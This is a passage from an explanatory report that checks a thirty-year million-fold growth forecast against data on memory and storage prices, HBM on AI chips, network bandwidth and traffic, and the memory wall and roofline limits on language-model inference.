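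According to AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, the price in McCallum's record fell by an average of 36% a year from 1957 to 2018. A buyer's dollar therefore bought 56% more memory each year, which is close to the million-fold rate. (The early entries aren't DRAM at all. They include vacuum tubes and magnetic cores, so the line runs through several technologies, much like Nordhaus's series for computing.)

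From 2010, the price of DRAM fell by only 15% a year. At that rate, DRAM would become ten times cheaper in fourteen years and about 140 times cheaper in thirty. AI Impacts also checked a second price series, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, which fell by 12% a year after 2010. The two series may share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

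The thirty years to April 2025 include both the fast and the slow period. In April 1995, a 16-megabyte memory module cost $499. By April 2025, a 32-gigabyte module cost $50, which is 2,000 times the capacity for a tenth of the price. After adjusting for inflation, memory per dollar grew about 42,000-fold.

The measured gain depends heavily on the start and end dates, because memory prices move in jumps. They fell by only a third between April 1991 and January 1996, from $45,000 to about $30,000 per gigabyte, then dropped to $5,250 by December 1996 and $906 by February 1998. Starting the comparison in December 1996 instead of April 1995 would cut the gain by a factor of six. DRAM prices returned to their 2009 level during the 2026 shortage, according to Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?*, and ending the comparison then reduces the thirty-year gain to less than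 5,000-fold.

Shortages are temporary, but the capacity of the chips themselves is also growing more slowly. Ma and Patterson report that the capacity of a DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years. Quadrupling every three years gives a million-fold increase in thirty years. Chips with 8 gigabits appeared in 2014, and the next quadrupling has taken more than ten years, because DRAM cells have become hard to shrink.

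### What a million dollars bought for particle physics

Computing centres for particle physics experiments have bought disks and processors for decades. In *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management*, a report for a planning exercise in American particle physics, Butler, Mount and Hildreth (2013) used these purchases to work out how the amount a million dollars could buy changed over three decades. Their data come from L3, an experiment at the European laboratory CERN, and from computing equipment at the SLAC laboratory in California for two other experiments, BaBar and ATLAS.

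Processing power per million dollars doubled about every 1.3 years on average, and disk capacity grew at nearly the same rate. Doubling every 1.3 years means growing about 9 million-fold in thirty years. These figures are some of the best evidence for Son's account of the past, because they are based on what buyers paid for working systems. But they cover only a few experiments, and Butler and colleagues noted that growth might have slowed markedly from about 2010.

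The number of disk accesses per second that a million dollars could buy hardly changed in two decades. To read a piece of data, the drive must move its arm to the right track and then wait for the disk to turn. At 7,200 turns a minute, one turn takes 8.3 milliseconds, so the average wait is half a turn, or 4.2 milliseconds. Good drives turned at that speed in the mid-1990s, and the largest drives still do. Faster drives exist, but they are expensive and hold less.

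A drive can therefore make about as many separate reads per second as it could thirty years ago, but it holds 4,000 times as much data, so the number of reads per second for each gigabyte has fallen by about the same factor. Reading a whole drive also takes longer. A 9-gigabyte drive from 1995 took roughly twenty minutes, and a 36-terabyte drive takes about a day and a half.

Butler and colleagues judged that the "30-year run of exponential growth in capacity per dollar is almost certainly over". They gave two reasons:

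- **The market was shrinking.** Laptops and other consumer devices were switching to flash, so the physicists could no longer rely on cheap disks made for a mass market.
- **The magnetized patches were nearly as small as they could get.** On the 4-terabyte drives of the time, the patches were close to the size at which they would no longer stay magnetized reliably. Methods to get around this were years from the market.

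They advised planning for disk capacity per dollar to double about every four years. When it doubled every year and a half, a computing centre could save money by replacing disks after three years. At the slower rate, it might do better to keep them for eight.

The prediction has held up well. The Mary Sue's *The Cost of a Gigabyte Over the Years* gives rounded disk prices of $1,000 per gigabyte in 1994, $100 in 1997, $10 in 2000, $1 in 2004 and $0.10 in 2010. The successive ten-fold falls took three, three, four and six years. The blogger stevej (2007) recorded a similar slowdown in shop prices, with disk capacity per dollar more than doubling every year in the late 1990s but growing by about 53% a year from 2002 to 2007.

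By 2024 the price had fallen to about $0.015, according to *4 Technology Curves*, an unsigned web page. Its figure is consistent with what large drives sold for. The price had fallen less than seven-fold in fourteen years, so capacity per dollar had doubled about every five years (a little over four after inflation). At that pace, it would grow only about 60-fold in thirty years, or 130-fold after inflation.

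The capacity of a disk drive never came close to growing a million-fold in thirty years. Mearian (2017), in *CW@50*, compares a 14-inch drive that held 200 megabytes with a 3.5-inch drive that held 10 terabytes, 50,000 times as much. Much of the gain in capacity per dollar came from drives that both cost less and held more.

### Flash and the memory in phones

In 1991 SunDisk, now SanDisk, sold a 20-megabyte flash drive for about $1,000, or $50,000 per gigabyte. Thirty years later, ordinary flash drives cost about 10 cents per gigabyte. Adjusted for inflation, that is almost exactly a million-fold improvement. Starting from this drive makes progress look greater, because the first product of its kind is usually expensive.

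Capacity per drive grew even more. By 2021 the largest flash drive held 100 terabytes, 5 million times as much as SunDisk's. But it cost about $40,000, so some of this gain came from putting more chips into one drive and charging more for it.

Flash prices fell fastest in the 2000s. Stevej's prices, which are probably in Australian dollars, fell from $158 per gigabyte in 2005 to about $25 in 2007. Prices have fallen more slowly since about 2010. Consumer drives went from roughly $1 per gigabyte in 2012 to about 5 cents in 2023, which is about 31% more capacity per dollar each year. At that rate, capacity per dollar would grow 3,500-fold in thirty years. Manufacturers achieved much of this growth by stacking cells in hundreds of layers and storing three or four bits in each cell. Ma and Patterson say flash capacity now doubles every three years, which gives about 1,000-fold in thirty years.

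Butler and colleagues had expected flash to go from ten times the price of disk to about three times within ten years. With flash at about 5 cents in 2023 and disk at about 1.5 cents, they were right. (Flash has since become more expensive in the same shortage as DRAM, TechSpot reports.)

The best test of Son's own memory forecast is the flash storage in phones. Apple's largest iPhone had 32 gigabytes in 2010, Son's starting point, and 2 terabytes in 2025. Capacity therefore grew 64-fold in fifteen years, when steady growth toward a million-fold in thirty would have required 1,000-fold. If capacity doubles every three years from 2025, the largest phone of 2040 will have about 64 terabytes, one five-hundredth of the 32 petabytes Son forecast. At 5 cents per gigabyte, 32 petabytes of flash would cost $1.6 million, whereas Son expected a handset with that much storage to cost 30,000 yen.

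### Why bandwidth grew and latency did not

To read a DRAM cell, the chip connects the cell's capacitor to a long wire and waits for an amplifier to detect a very small change in voltage. Smaller transistors barely speed this up, so latency has changed little. But each read opens a whole row of thousands of cells, and bandwidth has increased because engineers have found ways to send more of those bits out of the chip in parallel and at higher speed.

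McCallum's record, which lists the speed of many memory modules as well as their price, shows that bandwidth has grown while delay has barely changed. A module on sale in May 2012 could make 1,333 million transfers per second and took 13.5 nanoseconds to respond (9 clock ticks of 1.5 nanoseconds). A module from May 2022 could make 3,200 million transfers per second, 2.4 times as many, but took slightly longer to respond, at 13.75 nanoseconds (22 ticks of 0.625 nanoseconds).

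Those delays apply only when the chip has already opened the right row. Opening a new row roughly doubles the delay, to about 28 nanoseconds, compared with 70 for a typical module in 1995. Tam and colleagues give a higher rate of improvement for DRAM performance, 7% a year since the 1980s, but even that comes to less than eight-fold in thirty years.

Storage latency improved much more with the switch from disk to flash. A flash drive returns data in tens of microseconds, while a disk takes around ten milliseconds, including the time to move its arm, so the switch cuts the delay by a factor of several hundred. But this is a one-time gain, and flash is still far slower than DRAM.

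The bandwidth of the best processors has grown much faster than that of ordinary memory modules. The Pentium Pro could exchange about 530 megabytes per second with the rest of the computer, while a Blackwell chip can move 8 terabytes per second to and from its memory. That 15,000-fold gain is about a seventieth of the forecast million-fold gain, and achieving it required a different and more expensive way of packaging DRAM.

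### Memory on AI chips

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM chips mounted beside the processor. This short distance lets engineers connect each stack with a thousand or more data wires, instead of the 64 in an ordinary module. The newest HBM stacks deliver up to 2,048 gigabytes per second, compared with about 51 for a standard module of DDR5, the current type of memory for ordinary computers.

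Ma and Patterson list six generations of HBM. The table's last column is their maximum per stack multiplied by the number of stacks on each Nvidia chip.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (gigabytes per second) | Capacity per stack (gigabytes) | Nvidia chip | Stacks | Maximum per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | | | |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | V100 | 4 | 32 gigabytes, 1.2 terabytes per second |
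| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 24 | A100 | 5 | 120 gigabytes, 2.3 terabytes per second |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 24 | H100 | 5 | 120 gigabytes, 4.1 terabytes per second |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 48 | B100 | 8 | 384 gigabytes, 10 terabytes per second |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 64 | R100 | 8 | 512 gigabytes, 16.4 terabytes per second |

Bandwidth and capacity per stack both rose 16-fold in thirteen years, or 24% a year. At that rate, both would grow about 600-fold in thirty years. Only a factor of four in capacity came from denser DRAM chips, and the rest came from stacking up to sixteen chips instead of four. Bandwidth rose because each wire became eight times as fast and the number of wires doubled.

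Growth per AI chip was faster because Nvidia also went from four stacks to eight. From the HBM2 generation to HBM4, the maximum capacity per chip rose by 32% a year and the maximum bandwidth by 30%. These maximums are higher than what Nvidia usually sells. The H100, for example, launched with 80 gigabytes of memory and 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth.

Memory in actual products has grown at similar rates. Nvidia's P100 of 2016 had 16 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 0.73 terabytes per second, and the GB300 of 2025 has 288 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second for each GPU. Capacity grew 38% a year and bandwidth 30%. Over thirty years, those rates would increase capacity about 15,000-fold and bandwidth about 3,000-fold. Price-performance for the same two chips grew 49% a year, so memory has lagged behind arithmetic even on chips built for AI. Patel and Singh (2026) conclude in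 *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* that memory is now the main constraint on running language models.

HBM has also become more expensive. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, because taller stacks of denser chips are harder to make. DDR4, an ordinary type of DRAM, became 46% cheaper per gigabyte between 2022 and 2025. The HBM figures are less certain, since they come from a 2024 report by the bank Citi, which must have projected the 2025 price. Stanford's *Memory Prices* explains that manufacturers sell HBM under confidential contracts, so there is no public market price to check against.

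Stacking flash chips in the same way would provide much more capacity. SanDisk has proposed this under the name High Bandwidth Flash, and Ma and Patterson estimate that a stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack with the same read bandwidth. But reads would take microseconds to begin, and frequent writing would wear the cells out. The flash would suit a trained model's weights, which don't change while the model is running, but the processor would still need DRAM for the data it constantly rewrites.

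## Has communication speed grown a million-fold in thirty years?

No widely used type of link has become a million times faster in thirty years. Home connections came closest, with the fastest becoming about 350,000 times faster, while links between processors became only about 3,400 times faster. Internet traffic grew about a million-fold between 1995 and 2019, but partly because far more people were using the internet.

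The table gives the bandwidth of each type of link in bits per second.

| Link | Start | End | Factor | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One long-distance optical fibre | 3.4 gigabits (1986) | 70 terabits (2016) | 20,000 | 39% |
| Home connection, fastest | 28.8 kilobits (1995) | 10 gigabits (2025) | 350,000 | 53% |
| Home connection, ordinary fibre service | 28.8 kilobits (1995) | 1 gigabit (2025) | 35,000 | 42% |
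| Mobile phone, typical | 9.6 kilobits (1995) | 100 megabits (2025) | 10,000 | 36% |
| Data-centre network port | 100 megabits (1995) | 800 gigabits (2025) | 8,000 | 35% |
| Processor to processor | 4.2 gigabits (1995) | 14.4 terabits (2025) | 3,400 | 31% |

The fibre figures come from a review by the optical engineer Winzer. The home rows start with a fast dial-up modem and end with services that companies sell today, though the 10-gigabit service is available only in some places. A few companies sell even faster lines at high prices. The port row ends with the 800-gigabit ports that DE-CIX, an internet exchange operator, is now installing, according to Compare the Cloud's *DE-CIX crosses 220 terabits as AI infrastructure demand reshapes the internet exchange market*.

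The last row compares the connection that up to four Pentium Pros shared with the links that join a Blackwell chip to other Nvidia chips. The old connection had 64 data wires carrying 66 million bits per second each. The Blackwell chip has 72 pairs of wires carrying 200 billion bits per second each, so nearly all the gain came from faster signals rather than more wires.

Home users also pay more than they used to. An American home connection cost no more than about $20 a month in 2000, according to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001). By 2026 the average was about $80, according to *Internet traffic to reach 10 sextillion bytes next year* (Gresser, 2026). After inflation the price has roughly doubled, so speed per dollar has grown about half as much as speed.

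All of these figures are for bandwidth. Latency over long distances has hardly improved, because signals in a fibre already travel at about 70% of the speed of light.

### How a single fibre came to carry so much more

An optical fibre is a thin strand of glass that carries data as light. In the 1970s and 1980s the light faded so quickly that every ten kilometres or so, equipment had to convert it to an electrical signal and then send it on as new light. In the late 1980s engineers developed an amplifier, made of fibre containing the element erbium, that strengthens the light without converting it. The amplifier works on many colours of light at once, so engineers could send a separate stream of data on each colour without separate equipment for each one along the route.

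Winzer reports that the capacity of commercial systems then doubled every year for about five years in the late 1990s. Later equipment also fitted more bits into each signal. A simple system switches the light on and off, which gives one bit per signal. A modern one can send eight bits in each of the light's two polarizations by choosing among 256 combinations of the wave's strength and phase.

Laboratory records have grown much more slowly than commercial capacity. Three research groups first sent about 1 terabit per second through a fibre in 1996. The record for a standard fibre is now 450 terabits per second, set over 39 kilometres of fibre already installed in London, according to NICT's *World Record* (2026). That is only a 450-fold increase in thirty years, or 23% a year. The experiment used 1,273 colours of light and more than four times the range of wavelengths that commercial systems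 use. Light picks up more noise over longer distances, and the best result across 2,000 kilometres is just over 100 terabits per second, according to GlobeNewswire's *Researchers send 100 Tb/s of data over 2,000 km* (2026).

The faster records come from fibres with several cores, each carrying its own light. A Chinese group sent 3.2 petabits per second through 10.3 kilometres of 24-core fibre, according to Mediasat's *Chinese engineers push fiber to 3.2 Pbps on commercial hardware* (2026). That is 32 times what a standard commercial fibre can carry, but each core carried only about a third more than a standard fibre. Winzer compares the use of several cores with the switch to multi-core processors around 2005, because a single fibre core is also close to its capacity limit.

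The capacity of undersea cables also grew quickly at first and then more slowly. In Gresser's figures, leading cables went from 560 megabits per second in 1988 to 640 gigabits in 2000, or 80% growth a year, and then to 480 terabits in 2026, or 29% a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds that transatlantic capacity spurted from 1996 to 2001 and then stagnated for about fifteen years. It suggests that heavy investment during the dot-com boom caused both, though the page is marked as containing uncorrected errors.

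Over the whole 38 years, cable capacity grew about 860,000-fold. But the 1988 cable had two working pairs of fibres and the 2026 one has 24, so capacity per pair grew only about 70,000-fold.

### Nielsen's law and home connections

Nielsen's law is the observation that a high-end user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. Jakob Nielsen, an expert on website design, proposed it in 1998. Growth at 50% a year compounds to about 190,000-fold in thirty years, about a fifth of the million-fold forecast.

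Nielsen based his rule on his own connections, starting with a 300-bit-per-second modem in 1984. He measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998, which he rounded to 50%, and then 49% a year over the next decade, according to CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* (2019). One person's connections are a small sample, but the rule has held up well. Growth of 50% a year from his first modem gives about 5 gigabits per second in 2025, and high-end users in some cities can buy twice that speed.

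The highest speeds that companies advertised grew even faster for a time. In *Keeping Pace with Nielsen's Law*, Knittle (2016) of CableLabs, the cable industry's research organisation, put their growth at closer to 60% a year, which would come to 1.3 million-fold in thirty years. This is the best support for Son's claim among measurements of single links, but it covers the best service on offer, not what most people had.

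People's use of their connections has grown much more slowly. Advanced Television's *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'* reports an industry study which found that bandwidth demand per European home grew by almost 20% a year over five years. At that rate, demand would grow only about 240-fold in thirty years. Slow growth in demand may eventually hold back speeds too, because households mostly watch video and have little reason to pay for more bandwidth than they can use. According to Next TV's *Chart of the Week*, extending Nielsen's law to 2030 gives 73 gigabits per second. Reaching that from 10 gigabits per second in 2025 would take growth of 49% a year.

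Son forecast that network speed would rise from 1 gigabit per second in 2010 to 3 petabits per second by 2040. His starting point was probably home fibre, since Japanese companies already sold gigabit lines and long-distance fibres carried thousands of times more. At a steady rate, his forecast requires about 1,700-fold growth in the first fifteen years, but the fastest common home service grew about ten-fold. The Chinese 24-core fibre did pass 3 petabits per second in 2026, but it is a different kind of link from the home line Son probably had in mind.

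### Edholm's law

Phil Edholm, the chief technology officer of the Canadian equipment maker Nortel, divided connections into three groups: mobile phones, connections such as Wi-Fi that people can use in different places but not on the move, and fixed office networks. Edholm's law is the observation that the speeds of all three grow at similar exponential rates, with the slower ones trailing by a predictable number of years.

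IEEE Spectrum's *Edholm's Law of Bandwidth* gives figures for about 1999 and 2004, and a forecast for about 2009:

| Connection | About 1999 | About 2004 | Forecast for about 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone | 5–10 kilobits | 100 kilobits | 1 megabit |
| Home or Wi-Fi | 30–56 kilobits | 1–2 megabits | 10 megabits |
| Office network | 10 megabits | 100 megabits | 1 gigabit |

A ten-fold gain every five years is a million-fold gain in thirty. The five-year forecast was good. Third-generation phones reached about a megabit per second, and gigabit ports became standard on office computers.

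After that, office connections almost stopped getting faster. Most office computers still have a gigabit port, while ten-fold growth every five years would have given them 1.6 terabits per second by 2025. By the same calculation, phones would have reached 1.6 gigabits per second, about sixteen times the typical speed. Edholm had allowed for a slowdown like this, since he thought people might one day need no more speed and give up wired connections.

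IEEE Spectrum also reports a stronger claim by Hossein Eslambolchi, the president of AT&T Labs, that speeds double exactly every eighteen months. His evidence was that home connections went from 1,200 bits per second in 1980 to more than a megabit per second in 2001. That is about a thousand-fold in 21 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years, whereas doubling every eighteen months would have given about 16,000-fold. At the slower rate, speeds would grow only about 19,000-fold in thirty years.

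### Gilder's prediction

The technology writer George Gilder predicted in 1995 that deployed bandwidth would triple every year. Gray, who wrote the 1997 forecast with Bell, reports the prediction in *What Next?* (1999) and adds that it had so far been too pessimistic. Deployed bandwidth is the total capacity of the links that companies have installed, so it grows when they lay more cables as well as when each cable gets faster.

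Tripling every year gives about 200 trillion-fold growth in thirty years, which was never plausible. International internet bandwidth reached 2,259 terabits per second in 2026 (Brodsky, 2026, *International Internet Bandwidth Now Totals 2,259 Tbps*). If it had tripled every year since 1995, the worldwide total in 1995 would have been less than 4 bits per second.

Brodsky puts recent growth at 23% a year. This figure misses some of the growth, because private networks owned by large technology companies grow faster than the public internet. But growth has also slowed on wider measures. Demand for international bandwidth grew 45% in 2020 but 29% in 2024, according to *International Bandwidth Demand Surpasses 6.4 Pbps* (2025), by the research firm TeleGeography. The firm's *Connecting the AI Revolution* forecasts growth of 24% a year from 2025 to 2035, which would give about 600-fold growth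 if it continued for thirty years.

### Why traffic can grow faster than speed

In his 2019 Taipei speech, Son also said that internet traffic had grown a million-fold since 1995, as Chan reports. This is probably about right, although the exact factor depends on the starting month. Coffman and Odlyzko estimate that traffic on the main American networks rose from 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996, nearly a hundred-fold in two years. World traffic in 2019 was roughly 14 million times the first figure and 150,000 times the second. (The world estimates are from the International Telecommunication Union, which Gresser cites.)

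But traffic is the amount of data people send, which can grow without any link getting faster. The number of internet users rose from about 50 million in 1995 to 4.7 billion in 2020, more than ninety-fold, so if traffic grew a million-fold, traffic per user grew only about 11,000-fold. Some of that came from people spending more hours online. Companies also laid more cable, and Winzer reports that the total length of installed fibre has grown about 15% a year since 2000.

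Faster links don't automatically fill up, either. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its connection to the United States. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily records and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, while average use of the link fell from almost 60% of capacity to about 35%. JANET's press release had called use of the new capacity "brisk". DE-CIX now handles 48 exabytes (48 billion gigabytes) a year, which averages about 12 terabits per second, and has a total capacity of 220 terabits per second.

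Many investors in the 1990s believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months, which was true only in 1995 and 1996. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if it had doubled every three months until the end of 2000, each American user would have been receiving about 5 megabits per second around the clock, when most had a modem a hundred times slower. Coffman and Odlyzko expected traffic to keep roughly doubling each year until 2010, which they defined as annual growth of 70% to 150%. World traffic grew by 73% a year over that decade, just inside their range.

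Growth has slowed a great deal since. The International Telecommunication Union estimates that traffic rose from 3.7 zettabytes in 2020 to 7.9 in 2025 (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). That is 16% a year, which would compound to about a hundred-fold in thirty years. Gazettabyte's *Is network traffic growth dwindling to a trickle?* gives a similar estimate of about 20% a year and falling. AI could change this. Brodsky cites a study in which AI traffic on fixed networks grew by 90% in 2025, though its volume was still negligible next to video.

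### Studies that measured all three together

Koh and Magee, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built data series covering more than a hundred years for storing, transporting and transforming information. They measured each function rather than a particular device, so one series can run from old technologies to new ones. Their paper, *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, reports that these information technologies improved by 19% to 37% a year, which compounds to between about 180-fold and 13,000-fold over thirty years.

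They found steady exponential growth, with no sudden jumps when one technology replaced another and no clear sign of levelling off. This supports Son's idea that progress continues through changes of technology, but the growth rate was much lower than he claims. As with Nordhaus's figures for computing, the long-run average may hide faster growth in recent decades.

Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, estimated how much information all the world's devices could handle. They tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007, including books, video cassettes, hard disks and mobile phones. For each technology, they multiplied the number of devices by the performance per device, then added up the results.

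Their first results showed growth of 58% a year for general-purpose computing, 28% for two-way telecommunication and 23% for storage. Compounded over thirty years, these rates give increases of about 900,000-fold, 1,600-fold and 500-fold. A later revision raised computing to 61% and storage to 25%. Only computing grew at about the million-fold rate. These figures are world totals, so they increase when people buy more computers as well as when computers improve.

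The three rates aren't quite comparable because Hilbert and López counted computing as if every computer ran all the time and storage as if every device were full, but counted only the telecommunication that people actually used. They also measured information by the number of bits it would take up with the best compression available in 2007, so that a badly compressed picture wouldn't count as more information than a well compressed copy.

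Hilbert (2014), in *How much of the global information and communication explosion is driven by more…*, then separated the causes:

growth in capacity = growth in number of devices × growth in hardware per device × growth from better compression

The table gives his average annual rates for 1986–2007. The last column compounds the total for thirty years.

| Function | More devices | Better hardware | Better compression | Total | Factor after thirty years |
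|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computing | 8% | 49% | not measured | 61% | 1.6 million |
| Telecommunication, all | 8% | 7% | 10% | 28% | 1,600 |
| Telecommunication, digital only | 23% | 5% | 7% | 38% | 16,000 |
| Storage, all | 5% | 8% | 11% | 25% | 900 |
| Storage, digital only | 16% | 24% | 9% | 58% | 850,000 |

Better hardware alone would increase computing power about 160,000-fold in thirty years, and the growing number of computers supplies the remaining factor of ten. Digital storage grew at almost the same rate as computing. Total storage grew much more slowly because it includes paper, film and video cassettes, which held most of the world's information in 1986 and grew slowly.

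Better hardware contributed little to the growth of telecommunication. It improved the average subscription by 7% a year, which compounds to only about eight-fold in thirty years. The rate is low partly because hundreds of millions of new mobile phones, which carried little data, lowered the average in the 1990s. Once broadband spread, hardware per digital subscription improved by 18.5% a year from 2000 to 2007. Together with more subscriptions and better compression, this raised total digital telecommunication by 56% a year, close to the rate needed for million-fold growth in thirty years.

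## What happens when the three grow at different rates?

A task speeds up only as much as the part of the computer it is waiting for. If arithmetic becomes a million times faster and data movement only a thousand times faster, a task that mostly moves data gains about a thousand-fold. Only tasks that do a great deal of arithmetic on each piece of data gain the full million-fold. Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth or the speed of the links between chips, which undermines Son's premise that a whole computer improves about as much as its parts do.

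Suppose a task spends a share m of its time moving data and the rest calculating, one after the other. If calculation becomes a times faster and data movement b times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − m)/a + m/b)

If computing becomes a million times faster but moving data becomes only a thousand times faster, even a task that now spends 1% of its time moving data speeds up 91,000-fold, and then spends 91% of its time moving data. A chip can compute and move data at the same time, but this at most halves the total time.

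### Wulf and McKee's memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee called this problem the "memory wall". They weren't the first to see it coming. John Ousterhout had warned in 1990, after testing operating systems, that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, retell Wulf and McKee's argument, which goes roughly like this:

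1. A processor can calculate only as fast as data reaches it.
2. The data is either in a cache, a small and fast memory close to the processor, or in DRAM, which takes much longer to respond.
3. Suppose the cache holds four of every five pieces of data the processor needs. At one operation per clock tick, the processor then needs something from DRAM every five ticks.
4. If DRAM takes more than five ticks to deliver it, the processor finishes its work and waits. The total time now depends only on DRAM, and a faster processor would just wait longer.
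5. Processors and DRAM both improve exponentially, but processors improve faster. The delay, counted in ticks, therefore keeps growing until it passes five, or whatever higher number a better cache allows.

Wulf and McKee added that "the difference between diverging exponentials also grows exponentially", so a better cache only buys time.

The delay in ticks did grow. A typical memory module of 1995 took 70 nanoseconds to respond, or 14 ticks of a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro. By 2022 the delay had fallen to 28 nanoseconds, but a 5-gigahertz processor goes through 140 ticks in that time. By the reasoning in the third step, the processor's caches must supply more than 99% of the data to keep it busy.

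Chip makers managed this by adding caches. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (Etiemble, 2022) lists one level of cache in systems with Intel's 386 processor (1986) and four in those with IBM's Power8 (2014). The end of rising clock speeds around 2004 also helped, because the memory delay, measured in clock ticks, then grew more slowly.

But chip makers then put many cores on each chip, all of which need data. The main problem shifted from latency to bandwidth, which engineers can improve more easily. IBM raised the maximum memory bandwidth of its Power processors from 65 gigabytes per second in 2010 to 800 in 2021, according to Etiemble. That is 26% a year, which would compound to about 900-fold over thirty years.

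### How far arithmetic has pulled ahead

Gholami and colleagues compared server hardware over the twenty years from 1998. Peak computing speed rose 60,000-fold, memory (DRAM) bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between processors 30-fold. They fitted growth rates of 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4 times every two years, respectively. The table extends these rates to thirty years and compares the results with the improvement from the Pentium Pro of 1995 to the Blackwell chip of 2025.

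| Measure | Growth per year | Twenty years | Extended to thirty years | Pentium Pro to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | 73% | 60,000 | 14 million | 12.5 million |
| Memory bandwidth | 26% | 100 | 1,150 | 15,000 |
| Links between processors | 18% | 30 | 156 | 3,400 |

In both thirty-year columns, arithmetic passes Son's million-fold forecast, while memory and communication fall far short of it. The size of the gap is much less certain. At Gholami's rates, arithmetic grows about 12,000 times as much as memory bandwidth over thirty years, but in the comparison of two actual chips it grew only about 800 times as much.

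Both comparisons probably overstate the gap somewhat, because newer chips reach their peak speeds on shorter numbers, and a 16-bit number takes half as many bytes to move as a 32-bit one. Gholami and colleagues credit the switch to 16-bit arithmetic with more than a ten-fold gain in computing speed.

### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

Whether a task waits for data depends on its arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations it does for each byte it moves to or from memory:

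arithmetic intensity = operations / bytes moved

Multiplying intensity by memory bandwidth gives the number of operations per second that the memory can supply with data. The chip can't exceed its own peak either, so

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Engineers call this the roofline model, because a graph of speed against intensity rises in a straight line and then goes flat. The graph bends where intensity equals peak FLOP/s divided by bandwidth. A computation below that intensity is limited by bandwidth, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up, while one above it is limited by arithmetic speed.

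The table gives the bend for four Nvidia chips, calculated from specifications that Patel and Singh collected. The speeds are for 16-bit numbers and exclude the doubling that manufacturers claim for sparsity.

| Chip | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per byte at the bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 2.0 | 156 |
| H100 | 990 | 3.35 | 296 |
| H200 | 990 | 4.8 | 206 |
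| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 | 281 |

Computing speed rose about seven-fold and memory bandwidth four-fold from the A100 of 2020 to the B200, a Blackwell chip. Patel and Singh conclude that computing speed is growing faster than memory bandwidth. That is true of the whole period, but nearly all of the gap opened between the A100 and the H100. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 but has faster memory, and the B200 roughly returned to the H100's ratio of computing speed to memory bandwidth.

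The gap hasn't widened since, either. Nvidia's newest GPU design, Rubin, has 22 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and performs up to 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second with sparsity. Blackwell's comparable peak is 18 to 20 quadrillion, so arithmetic and memory bandwidth have both grown 2.5 to 2.8 times, while the links between GPUs have only doubled in speed. Chip designers can evidently keep memory in step with arithmetic for a generation or two when they are willing to pay for it, so it is risky to assume that Gholami's gap will keep widening for another thirty years.

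### A language model with one user and with many

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It can process all the tokens of a prompt together, but it writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each new token, the chip has to read all the model's weights from memory again.

A B200 chip has 192 gigabytes of memory and can read 8 terabytes per second from it. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits in memory, and the chip can read all the weights about 57 times a second. Each token requires reading all the weights once, so a single user gets at most about 57 tokens per second.

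Each two-byte weight takes one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, the roofline formula gives 8 trillion FLOP/s, or 0.4% of the chip's peak. A new chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would still generate 57 tokens per second.

Serving several users together, which engineers call batching, makes much better use of the chip. The chip reads each weight once and uses it for every user's next token, so the intensity rises in proportion to the number of users. At about 281 users, the chip reaches the bend in the roofline and could in principle write 16,000 tokens per second, though each user still gets only 57.

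In practice it can't serve nearly that many, because each conversation needs its own memory. The model stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache and reads them back for each new token. Patel and Singh calculate that this cache takes 1.3 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens of conversation in a recent model of this size. After loading the weights, a B200 has 52 gigabytes left, enough for about 40 such conversations. The chip then reads 192 gigabytes for each round of tokens and generates about 1,700 tokens per second in total, a tenth of what its arithmetic speed would allow. At 128,000 tokens the cache grows to 43 gigabytes, and only one conversation fits.

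Gholami and colleagues measured the same effect on an Intel processor. They compared GPT-2, which writes text one token at a time, with BERT-Base, which processes a whole passage at once. The models are about the same size and do about the same number of operations, but GPT-2 took much longer because it had to fetch far more data. They tested one request at a time, which is the worst case, and note that large batches and long prompts would narrow the difference.

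### A million times the arithmetic and a thousand times the bandwidth

Suppose that in thirty years a chip can do a million times as much arithmetic per second as the B200 but has only a thousand times its memory bandwidth. Gholami's rates would produce a much larger gap over the same period. The table shows the most total tokens per second the chip could generate with the same 70-billion-weight model. These figures leave out the key-value caches, which would lower them.

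| Users at once | B200 | Arithmetic × 1 million, bandwidth × 1,000 | Both × 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 57,000 | 57 million |
| 281 | 16,000 | 16 million | 16 billion |
| 281,000 | 16,000 | 16 billion | 16 billion |

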